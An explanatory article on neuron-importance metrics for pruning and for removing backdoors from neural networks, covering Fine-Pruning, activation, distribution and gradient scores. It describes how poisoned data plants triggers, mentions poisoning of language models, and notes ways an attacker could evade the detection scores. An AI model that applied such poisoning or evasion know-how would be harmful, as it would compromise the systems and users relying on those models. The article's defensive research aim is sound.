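# Neuron importance metrics for pruning and backdoor removal in neural networks

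## What is a backdoor, and why might pruning neurons remove it?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a neural network. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives the output the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built what became the standard example, a traffic-sign classifier that recognised stop signs normally but classified them as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker. To check that this worked outside the dataset, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

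Anyone who outsources training, downloads a trained model or collects training data from strangers risks ending up with a backdoored model. Using a larger training set does little to reduce this risk. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of malicious documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows.

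In one family of repairs, the defender gives every neuron in the trained network an importance score and deletes the neurons whose ranking makes them suspect. Understanding why this might or might not work requires knowing what a neuron computes.

### Inside a layer

A network consists of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another:

a = φ(wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w a table of weights, b a list of biases and φ the activation function. Each neuron uses one row of w. It multiplies each input by the corresponding weight, adds the products and its bias, and applies φ to the sum to get its activation. The usual φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.1 turns the inputs 2 and 0.5 into 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. For the inputs 1 and 2, the sum is −1.4, so the activation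 is 0. A neuron is called dormant if its activation stays near zero on clean inputs. The last layer produces one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers. In these layers, a small block of weights called a filter slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The result is a map, called a channel, of where the filter's pattern occurs. Because all positions in a channel share one filter, pruning researchers treat the whole channel as one neuron.

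Batch normalisation, a step that follows many convolutional layers, subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned bias, both specific to that channel.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, which is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on an input, its weights get zero gradient from that input. Further training on clean images can therefore leave a neuron unchanged if only the trigger activates it, which is one reason to delete such neurons instead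 of retraining them.

### What pruning does to the network

Pruning a neuron means that later layers no longer receive its output. In a dense layer, this deletes one row of the weight matrix w, one bias, and the weights in the next layer that multiply the neuron's output. In a convolutional layer, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines it as removing one output channel. Most methods represent pruning with a mask that has a 0 for each removed neuron and a 1 for each kept one. Some first learn fractional mask values and then round them.

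Implementations of pruning differ. In the reference code for Adversarial Neuron Pruning (2021), the mask multiplies only the batch-normalisation scale, so a "pruned" neuron still outputs its bias as a constant. *TARE* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of backdoor defences, lists this among three details that mattered when reproducing the method.

Engineers have pruned neural networks since the 1980s, long before backdoors were a concern, to make them smaller. They often removed single weights. Removing a weight cuts one connection and leaves the neuron's other connections in place. Removing a whole neuron is less precise because it eliminates everything the neuron contributed, but it leaves far fewer candidates to evaluate. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) prunes a ResNet-18 image network in which 1% of the neurons is 48, so a defender has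 to rank about 4,800 neurons instead of roughly 11 million weights.

The procedure is much the same whatever the score:

1. Compute a score for every neuron.
2. Rank the neurons by score.
3. Prune from the suspect end of the ranking.
4. Measure how well the network still classifies clean inputs.
5. Stop when the loss of accuracy exceeds what the defender will accept; otherwise go back to step 3, or to step 1 if the scores need refreshing.

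Step 4 checks only the clean task. Nothing in the loop measures the backdoor, since the defender has no trigger to test with.

### How poisoned data installs a backdoor

The most common way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the images, labels them as the target class and leaves the rest alone. Training then runs as usual. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that this works because the trigger is easy to learn and is the only thing in a mislabelled image that predicts its label, since the rest of the image contradicts it. The other images don't contain the trigger, so the network has to learn the ordinary features to classify them.

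A backdoor barely affects accuracy on clean inputs. In a handwritten-digit experiment, Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a source digit with a target digit. The backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, so a buyer who tests such a network on clean data has no reason to reject it. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits.

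A backdoor attack can succeed with very little poisoned data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed around 50 poisoned samples in a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 to succeed more than 90% of the time. Pruning experiments tend to poison a much larger share of the data. Li and colleagues poisoned 8% or 10% in their main tests, and they name rates of 1% and below as a weakness of their method, because the backdoor is then harder to separate from clean features. Good results at 10% may therefore overstate how well a defence works at lower rates.

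*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who alter the weights of a released model instead of its training data. Inspecting the training set would not reveal such a backdoor.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers measure a backdoored network's clean accuracy and attack success rate before and after repair. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the network classifies as the attacker's target class.

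CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 10,000 test images in ten equal classes. If a backdoored network classifies 9,300 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 93%. Suppose the target class is "aeroplane". The tester adds the trigger to the 9,000 images from the other classes and counts how many the network classifies as aeroplanes. If the count is 8,910, the attack success rate is 99%. If the pruned network then classifies 9,200 clean images correctly and 180 triggered images as aeroplanes, clean accuracy has dropped to 92% and the attack success rate to 2%.

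Including the aeroplanes can make the attack look more successful than it is. If a perfect repair stopped every other triggered image from being classified as an aeroplane, and the network still recognised 930 of the 1,000 real aeroplanes, the attack would appear to succeed on 9.3% of inputs. Abbasi and colleagues' definition does not exclude the target class. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) does exclude it, and reports that a network never trained on poisoned data still put up to 1.18% of triggered inputs in the target class, so the measured success rate may not be zero even when there is no backdoor.

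A low attack success rate also doesn't show whether the network classifies triggered inputs correctly. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering 20 attacks and 32 defences, therefore separately reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that get their original, correct class.

### What the defender has and lacks

In most of this research, the defender has the trained network, including all its weights, and a small set of trustworthy samples. Li and colleagues allow 1% of the training set, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. *BackdoorBench* allows its fine-tuning defences 5%, or 2,500 images. The defender does not have the poisoned data, does not know the trigger or the target class, and may not know whether the network has a backdoor.

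Without the trigger, a defender can use only some importance scores. They can run clean images through the network and record activations, compute gradients on those images, perturb neurons and measure the effect, or examine the weights alone. They cannot compare each neuron's activation with and without the trigger (the trigger-activated change), which would be the direct test. They also cannot measure the attack success rate, so they cannot tell when they have pruned enough neurons.

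Researchers know all of this because they planted the backdoors in their own test networks. If a study uses this knowledge to score neurons or to decide when to stop pruning, it relies on an oracle, and its result shows what pruning could achieve with information that a real defender lacks.

### The attacks that recur in results

Eight names turn up again and again in the tables of this literature:

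- BadNets: a small fixed patch on mislabelled images, from Gu and colleagues.
- Blend: a pattern mixed faintly into the whole image, from Chen and colleagues.
- Trojan: a trigger that the attacker derives from a trained network and then retrains that network to obey, from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning attack on neural networks*.
- Input-aware, or Dynamic: a trigger that differs from one input to the next, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*.
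- WaNet: a slight warping of the image that people rarely notice, from *WaNet* (2021).
- Clean-label (CL or LC): poisoned images that keep plausible labels but are hard to classify, so that the network relies on the trigger, from Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*.
- SIG: a faint sinusoidal wave laid over images whose labels stay as they were, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019).
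- Feature collision (FC): altered images whose internal representation lies close to that of a different image, from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018).

The original feature collision attack targeted one chosen test image and used no trigger, so it fits awkwardly in this list. Li and colleagues test a version with a varying trigger and a single source class, so its success rates are not directly comparable with those of the other attacks.

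### The spare-capacity hypothesis

The case for pruning began with Gu and colleagues, who averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network separately over clean and triggered images. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger left the other neurons' activations unchanged. The three groups also helped cause the backdoor's errors. In a classifier for Swedish signs that reused this layer, amplifying the inputs to those neurons twentyfold reduced accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, an early hint that the neurons behind the backdoor were not perfectly separate from those used for clean images.

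In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues hypothesized that a network that learns a backdoor without losing accuracy on clean inputs must have had spare capacity, and that the backdoor uses neurons those inputs leave dormant. Work on compression had already found that removing a large fraction of the neurons in many networks barely reduces their accuracy. If the backdoor relies on these dispensable neurons, a defender can remove it by pruning them, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

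The difficulty is that a score of importance for the clean task is not a score of harm. Four imaginary neurons show the gap:

| Neuron | Mean activation, clean inputs | Mean activation, triggered inputs | Effect of pruning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | None |
| B | 0.0 | 3.1 | Backdoor weakens |
| C | 1.9 | 1.9 | Clean accuracy falls |
| D | 2.6 | 4.8 | Backdoor weakens and clean accuracy falls |

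The defender can see only the clean column, where A and B are indistinguishable. This does no harm, because removing A does not reduce accuracy. D is a problem because it ranks as the most important of the four neurons. A defender who prunes the lowest-ranked neurons first will remove C, and lose the accuracy that depends on it, before reaching D.

Liu and colleagues themselves showed that an attacker who expects pruning can create neurons like D by putting the clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons. ReLU makes this possible because its output has no upper limit and a backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron is active instead of on which neurons are active. Overlap may also arise when the attacker doesn't plan for pruning. Li and colleagues suspect that this happens in feature collision attacks, which push the backdoor's features, and with them its neurons, onto those of clean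 images.

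## How do activation scores choose neurons to prune?

The simplest importance score is a neuron's mean activation on clean inputs. If a(x) is the neuron's activation on input x and the defender has N clean inputs, the score is

s = (a(x₁) + a(x₂) + … + a(x_N)) / N

In a convolutional layer, the defender also averages activations over every position in the channel. The defender prunes the lowest-scoring neurons first because, under the spare-capacity hypothesis, the backdoor is in neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs.

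### How strongly and how often

A neuron's mean activation depends on both how strongly and how often it activates. Suppose one neuron outputs 50 on one image in a hundred and zero on the rest, while another outputs 0.3 on every image. Their means are 0.5 and 0.3, so pruning the lowest mean first would remove the second neuron. Pruning the neuron with the most zero outputs would instead remove the first, which outputs zero on 99% of images.

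Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, defined such a score, the average percentage of zeros (APoZ):

APoZ = (number of zero outputs) / (N × M)

Here N is the number of images and M is the number of positions in the channel. Neurons with high scores are removed. The score was designed for compression and worked well for that purpose. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, pruning reduced one layer from 50 neurons to 24 and another from 500 to 252. After retraining, accuracy was 99.26%, compared with 99.31% before pruning.

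Neurons that output zero on most inputs are common in ordinary networks. In VGG-16, an image classifier with no known backdoor, Hu and colleagues counted 631 neurons that output zero more than 90% of the time. The average neuron in its last convolutional layer output zero 93% of the time. A defender who finds many such neurons in that layer therefore learns little about whether the network has a backdoor.

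Compression researchers have also scored channels by the variance or entropy of their output. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes these scores alongside APoZ.

### Fine-Pruning step by step

Liu and colleagues turned mean activation into a backdoor defence and tested it on three networks. The first recognised faces and identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one target person. The second recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it answer with the next digit up. The third detected traffic signs, and a sticky note made it put a sign in either of the two wrong categories. Their procedure, Fine-Pruning, runs as follows:

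1. Run clean validation inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Prune the neuron with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy.
3. Continue in ascending order until clean accuracy has dropped by more than 4 percentage points.
4. Fine-tune what remains on clean data.

Pruning was limited to the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features sparsely, so removing a neuron there changes the network's behaviour more than removing one in an earlier layer. The first three steps take little compute because they only require running the network, not computing gradients.

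As more neurons were pruned, clean accuracy and attack success rate went through roughly three phases. At first both stayed the same, because pruning removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated. Then the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held, as pruning reached neurons that only the trigger activated. Finally, clean accuracy fell too, once pruning reached neurons that clean inputs used.

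The attack success rate dropped sharply only after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender cannot see that drop, so the stopping rule in step 3 is to continue pruning until clean accuracy falls. This works if the backdoor neurons all come earlier in the ranking than the neurons needed for the clean task.

Pruning alone lowered the attack success rate in all three networks, from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The table compares these results with those that include fine-tuning, for which Liu and colleagues report slightly different starting values.

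| Attack success rate | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

After the full procedure, clean accuracy stayed at 97.8% for the face network, fell from 99.0% to 98.8% for the speech network, and rose from 84.9% to 87.3% for the traffic-sign network.

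The traffic-sign figures are not comparable with the other two. That attack had no single target class, so Liu and colleagues computed its success rate as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. This measure counts any error on a triggered sign as a success, even if the backdoor did not cause it.

### Why fine-tuning alone can miss the backdoor

Fine-tuning by itself left the traffic-sign backdoor almost intact. Silent ReLU neurons get no gradient, and this holds for their outgoing weights as well as their incoming ones. Let z be a neuron's weighted sum, a its activation and v a weight that carries its output to the next layer. The gradients of the loss L are

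∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · φ′(z) · x

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂z′) · a

where z′ is the weighted sum of the neuron that receives the output. If z is negative on every clean image, φ′(z) and a are always zero, so fine-tuning changes neither w nor v. A mean-activation score puts exactly such neurons first in line for pruning, so the two steps complement each other.

The face network doesn't fit this account, since fine-tuning alone brought its attack success rate to 0%. Liu and colleagues do not say why. Its backdoor neurons may have had low average activations but still fired on at least one clean image, which would have given them a gradient during fine-tuning.

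Fine-tuning after pruning repaired clean accuracy and also cut the speech backdoor's success rate from 13% to 2%. The part of the backdoor that survived pruning was presumably in neurons that clean inputs activate, so gradients could reach it during fine-tuning. The same mechanism explains why Liu and colleagues kept the fine-tuning step for attackers who anticipate pruning. Fine-tuning AlexNet, the network they used for speech, took less than an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

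### Does low clean activation mark a backdoor neuron?

Fine-Pruning assumes that backdoor neurons activate weakly on clean data and that neurons which activate weakly on clean data are dispensable. Either assumption can be false even when the other is true.

A neuron that detects a rare but useful feature has a low mean activation. If it outputs 5 on 1% of clean images and zero on the others, its score is 0.05, and pruning will remove it before neurons that contribute a little on every image. A small clean dataset makes the problem worse. When a feature appears in one image per thousand, a random sample of 500 images has a 61% chance of containing none. In that case the neuron scores zero, just like a neuron that only a trigger activates. The stopping rule offers little protection, because losing a class that makes up 1% of the test images lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage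 point.

Hu and colleagues' compression experiments suggest how much accuracy can depend on mostly silent neurons as a group. They removed neurons whose APoZ was more than one standard deviation above their layer's mean, about 16% of each layer. Pruning two layers of VGG-16 this way lowered its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five most probable) from 88.4% to 85.9%, and pruning eight layers at once lowered it to 46.7%. Errors compound from layer to layer, so the larger drop isn't evidence that any one of those neurons was important, and some of them were silent only relative to more active neurons in their layer. Retraining brought accuracy back to 89.6%, but it took more than 10,000 steps on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and a defender with 500 clean images has much less data to retrain on.

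The other half of the premise fails when the trigger changes how strongly an already active neuron fires. *UNIT* (2024) found that selected backdoor neurons in a CIFAR-10 network had significantly larger activations on 1,000 triggered images than on 1,000 clean ones. That increase alone does not show whether the neurons were inactive on clean images, like the imaginary neuron B, or already active, like neuron D, which would not be pruned under this score.

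*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) sorts filters into backdoor, clean, hybrid and redundant ones. A filter is hybrid if pruning it raises the loss on both the backdoor and clean tasks. Pruning removes a whole filter, so no threshold on mean clean activation can separate a hybrid filter's two functions.

Liu and colleagues point out that a trigger could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. Pruning those neurons would then be the wrong remedy, because deleting a neuron has the same effect on later layers as suppressing it completely. The defender would impose part of the trigger's effect on every input.

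### Scores from the whole distribution

Zheng, Tang and colleagues use the full distribution of a neuron's activations rather than the mean, which reduces them to one number, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022). They measure the distribution before the activation function because ReLU would distort it. For a convolutional neuron, they take the largest value in the channel's map as its pre-activation.

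Over a large set of images, the pre-activations of an ordinary neuron roughly follow a bell curve, or Gaussian. Zheng and colleagues observed two overlapping bell curves in backdoor neurons when some of the images carried the trigger. If a fraction ρ of the images is poisoned, they model the distribution as

(1 − ρ) · N(μ, σ²) + ρ · N(μ̂, σ̂²)

where N(μ, σ²) is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and the hats mark the values for triggered images. In an ordinary neuron the two means nearly coincide. In a backdoor neuron they lie far apart. This allows the clean mean to be high or low, so a busy neuron can still look suspicious. Zheng and colleagues derive two scores from the model, for defenders with different data.

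The first uses differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution p is:

h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

Zheng and colleagues rescale each neuron's pre-activations to mean 0 and variance 1 and compute their entropy, h. Among all distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, which is 1.42 when the variance is 1. An ordinary neuron should score close to this maximum, and a neuron with two separate peaks should score lower. For example, if a neuron's pre-activations have a mean of 0 on clean images and a mean of 10 on the 10% of images with a trigger, with a variance of 1 in each group, its entropy after rescaling is about 0.59. Within each layer, the defender prunes neurons whose entropy is more than u standard deviations below the layer's average. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10.

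The defender needs the poisoned training set to see the second peak, but doesn't need to know which images in it are poisoned. Most defenders don't have this training set.

The second score needs only clean images and a network with batch normalisation. During training, batch normalisation keeps running averages of each channel's mean and variance, and the finished network stores them. If the training data contained triggers, the stored values describe clean and triggered images together. The defender computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images and compares them with the stored μ_BN and σ_BN through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For two Gaussians it is

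D = log(σ_BN / σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_BN)²) / (2σ_BN²) − ½

If the stored and measured values agree, D is 0. In the same example, batch normalisation stores a mean of 1 and a variance of 10, which gives D ≈ 0.75. The defender prunes neurons whose D lies more than u standard deviations above the layer's average.

Zheng and colleagues tested both scores on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The entropy score brought every attack's success rate below 9%, and the batch-normalisation score brought them all to about 7% or less. Neither lowered clean accuracy by a full point. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, both scores cut the success rates of six of the seven attacks to below 2%. Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection on the image, still succeeded 17% of the time under the entropy score and 24% under the batch-normalisation score, perhaps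 because its two distributions lie closer together.

The batch-normalisation score took 0.39 seconds with 500 images, compared with 14.59 seconds for Fine-Pruning. It needed only ten clean images to repair the networks with BadNets, clean-label and Blend backdoors.

Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) concluded that the best pruning criterion was the ℓ∞ norm of a neuron's activations, which is their largest absolute value. But in Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, pruning by that norm left six of the seven attacks with success rates of 88% or more.

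Both distribution scores depend on how much of the training data was poisoned. If the share of poisoned images in the worked example falls from 10% to 1%, the entropy rises from 0.59 to about 1.13, much nearer the value for an ordinary neuron, and D falls from 0.75 to about 0.10. An attacker who supplies the finished network can evade the second score more easily, by overwriting the stored mean and variance with clean values and adjusting the channel's scale and bias to compensate. The network then computes exactly what it did before, but D is close to zero. The second score also can't be computed for networks without batch normalisation, which include most transformers.

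### Later judgements and other architectures

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* that existing scores, including inactivity on clean inputs, often agree poorly with the changes a trigger causes in the latent representation, and that this makes backdoor removal ineffective. When they ran Fine-Pruning on a CIFAR-10 network with a fixed pruning ratio of 20%, the BadNets backdoor kept a success rate of 100%, while the success rates of five other attacks fell to 14% or less. This pattern conflicts with some earlier measurements.

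The BadNets failure may be due to the fixed pruning ratio of 20% rather than the ranking. In Liu and colleagues' networks, the backdoor stopped working only after pruning removed at least 68% of the last convolutional layer. Pruning only 20% may therefore stop before it reaches the backdoor neurons, even if the score ranks them correctly.

Liu and colleagues tested three convolutional networks, all using ReLU, and warned that the defence might not carry over to other designs. There are two reasons to take the warning seriously. First, if an activation function can output negative numbers, a neuron that gives +3 on half the images and −3 on the other half is highly active but has a mean of zero. Averaging absolute values would fix that. Second, a low score may no longer go with a zero gradient, because many other activation functions have a non-zero slope where ReLU's slope is zero. This problem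 is harder to fix.

Researchers have tried activation-based pruning in spiking neural networks, where a neuron accumulates input over time and emits a spike, a 1 instead of a 0, when the total crosses a threshold. The natural counterpart of mean activation in these networks is the firing rate. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) tested Fine-Pruning, but the procedure it describes prunes the neurons with the *highest* activation, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' order. It reports that the defense mostly failed. On one dataset the attack success rate was still 89% afterwards, with clean accuracy at 90%, and on another it stayed at 100% while clean accuracy went from 68% to 67%. Because of the reversed order, these results do not test whether neurons with low activation carry the backdoor.

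Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, cite that study for a stronger claim. They write that nearly every neuron in a spiking network is indispensable, because information lies in the timing of spikes, and that pruning therefore greatly reduces clean accuracy while barely weakening the attack. The figures above support the claim about the attack but not the one about clean accuracy, which hardly changed on either dataset.

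Riaño and colleagues tested this more directly in 2026. They pruned convolutional and transformer-based spiking networks in ascending order of firing rate on clean data and stopped after accuracy fell by 4 points, as Liu and colleagues had. The attack success rate did not change in three of the settings and fell by at most 28 percentage points in the others. They found no dormant neurons for the method to remove. Their trigger may also be an especially hard case for this kind of score, because it changes when events reach the network but not how many occur at each pixel, and a firing rate loses that timing by averaging over time.

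## How do gradient scores work, and why do they rank the same neurons differently?

Mean activation measures how strongly a neuron responds to clean inputs, but not whether the rest of the network uses that response. A neuron can be active on every image while later layers multiply its output by weights close to zero. Gradient scores also account for how quickly the loss changes when the neuron's output changes.

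### The first-order Taylor score

Let L(a) be the loss on one image when a neuron has activation a. Pruning the neuron sets a to zero, so it changes the loss by exactly L(0) − L(a). A defender could measure this change by deleting each neuron in turn and running the clean data again. For the VGG-16 image network, that takes one run for each of its 4,224 convolutional channels, and every deletion changes the values for the remaining channels.

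A Taylor expansion estimates all of these costs together. It replaces the loss curve with its tangent at the current activation:

L(0) ≈ L(a) − a · ∂L/∂a

The predicted change in loss is therefore −a · ∂L/∂a. If a is 2.0 and the gradient is −0.3, removing the neuron should raise the loss by 0.6. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, use the absolute value as the score:

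s = |a · ∂L/∂a|

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, yields ∂L/∂a, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the activation a, for every neuron in one pass. A channel's score is calculated by averaging the product of a and ∂L/∂a over all positions, taking the absolute value, and then averaging over images.

Because the score uses the absolute value of the predicted change in loss, a neuron can rank as important even if removing it should lower the loss. Molchanov and colleagues tested this choice in a VGG-16 trained to recognise bird species, using the exact change in loss from removing each neuron. Pruning the neurons with the smallest absolute change preserved more accuracy than pruning those with the lowest signed change. They explain that large changes in either direction make the network unstable as they accumulate.

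There is a second reason for the absolute value, and it also explains why it comes before the average over images. If the weights v carry a neuron's output to the next layer, then

a · ∂L/∂a = Σ v · ∂L/∂v

Training drives the average gradient of every weight towards zero, so the average of a · ∂L/∂a also approaches zero, even for an indispensable neuron. On individual images the product is still positive or negative, and its spread indicates the neuron's importance. The mean absolute value measures this spread. It is about 0.8σ if the values follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes a common variant that averages each weight's gradient over the data before taking absolute values. In a fully trained network, that variant risks ranking neurons by the noise left in the average.

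A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every clean image has a Taylor score of exactly zero, and removing it leaves the loss on those images unchanged. Its mean activation is also zero, so both scores rank it lowest. The rankings differ for neurons that activate weakly but strongly affect the loss, or that activate strongly but have little effect on it.

First-order scores remain common. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) lists several recent methods that use them, but notes that gradients require computing time and memory. Researchers also use first-order scores to rank attention heads in language models.

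### Second-order and Fisher scores

A tangent ignores the curvature of the loss. Adding the next term of the expansion gives

L(0) − L(a) ≈ −g · a + ½ · h · a²

where g is the gradient and h the second derivative. In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, applied this to single weights. They dropped the first term, reasoning that a trained network sits at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. For a weight u, that leaves

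s = ½ · h · u²

They also ignored how deleting one weight changes how much deleting another raises the error. Including those interactions would have required the Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of weights, which has about 6.5 million entries for their digit-recognition network of some 2,600 weights. On that network, deleting the weights with the lowest scores raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used all the second derivatives and reported that using the simpler score often removes the wrong weights.

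Fisher scores estimate the curvature from gradients alone. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, multiply each neuron's output by a mask value of 1 and take the gradient with respect to the mask. For image n this gradient, gₙ, is a · ∂L/∂a, summed over positions in a channel. If the network's predicted probabilities match the data, the average squared gradient equals the average curvature. The score for N images is then

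s = (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_N²) / 2N

The Taylor score averages the absolute values of the same products, while the Fisher score takes half the average of their squares. Squaring gives more weight to rare, large effects. Suppose neuron A's product is 0.1 on every image, while neuron B's is 3 on one image in a hundred and zero on the rest. Their Taylor scores are 0.1 and 0.03, so B is pruned first. If they are ranked by Fisher score instead, A is pruned first, because it scores 0.005 and B scores 0.045. A defender worried about losing rare but useful features might prefer the Fisher score, although Theis and colleagues found that the two performed similarly on a network that predicts where people look in a picture.

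Researchers disagree about whether to drop the first-order term. Theis and colleagues found that including it made pruning worse, but *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that gradients in trained convolutional networks are rarely zero and that including the term significantly improved results. A defender has another reason to be careful about dropping it, because even if the attacker trained the network to a perfect minimum on poisoned data, the average gradient on a few hundred clean images may not be zero.

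### Gradient size alone

Neurons can also be ranked by the size of the gradient alone, without multiplying by the activation. This measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the neuron's activation. Pruning can change the activation by a large amount, or not at all if the neuron is already silent.

Gradient size also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's predictions, but it doubles the neuron's activation and halves both ∂L/∂a and the gradients of its incoming weights. This can change the neuron's position in a ranking by mean activation or gradient size. Its Taylor score stays the same because the changes in activation and gradient cancel. An attacker who supplies the finished weights could use this rescaling to move a backdoor neuron up or down a gradient-size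 ranking.

### When the estimates fail

A neuron can have a zero gradient even when removing it would raise the loss. Suppose the loss is ½(a₁ + a₂ − 2)² and both activations are 1. The loss and both gradients are zero, so each neuron gets a first-order score of 0, but removing either one raises the loss to ½. The second-order score matches this increase because the second derivative h is 1, which gives ½ · 1 · 1² = ½.

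Neither score correctly predicts the effect of removing both neurons. The loss rises to 2, twice the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. With a different loss, ½(a₁ − a₂)², removing one neuron raises the loss by ½, but removing both leaves it unchanged because they had been cancelling each other out. Any method that scores neurons one at a time and adds up the scores has this problem. Le Cun and colleagues found that their summed scores predicted the real error well until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30% of the network, but not beyond that. Fine-Pruning had to remove most of a layer's neurons before the backdoors failed, so a defender may well have to prune past the point where such sums are reliable.

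Recomputing the scores during pruning helps. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) usually removed about 2% of the original neurons at a time before updating the scores. On a ResNet-18 without fine-tuning, scores fixed at the start did clearly worse than updated ones, even when the fixed scores measured the exact effect of removing each neuron. Fine-tuning makes the difference much smaller. When they removed 10,000 neurons from a larger network in one step and then fine-tuned it, its error was 25.3%, compared with 24.6% for gradual pruning.

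Gradient scores can also underestimate a neuron's importance when the loss is saturated. Suppose a network chooses between two classes with loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin in favour of the correct class, and a single neuron with activation 10 supplies the whole margin of 10. The network gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, so the loss curve is nearly flat and the Taylor score is only 0.00045. Removing the neuron makes the two classes equally likely and raises the loss by 0.69, about 1,500 times as much. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 0.0027, because the curvature is tiny there too. Networks are often this confident on images they were trained on, and a defender's clean data may include some of those images.

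### How well do the scores predict the cost of removal?

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues measured exactly how much removing each neuron changed the network's loss, then compared the resulting ranking with rankings from scores that take less compute. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the correlation within each layer, averaged across layers, for VGG-16 trained on bird images and AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

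| Score | VGG-16, birds | AlexNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Average percentage of zeros | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| First-order Taylor | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The Taylor score did at least as well as the others in both networks, and Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to compute in the paper's implementation. Comparing neurons in different layers was harder. In the bird network, dividing each score by the root of the sum of squared scores in its layer raised the correlation over all layers from 0.14 to 0.73.

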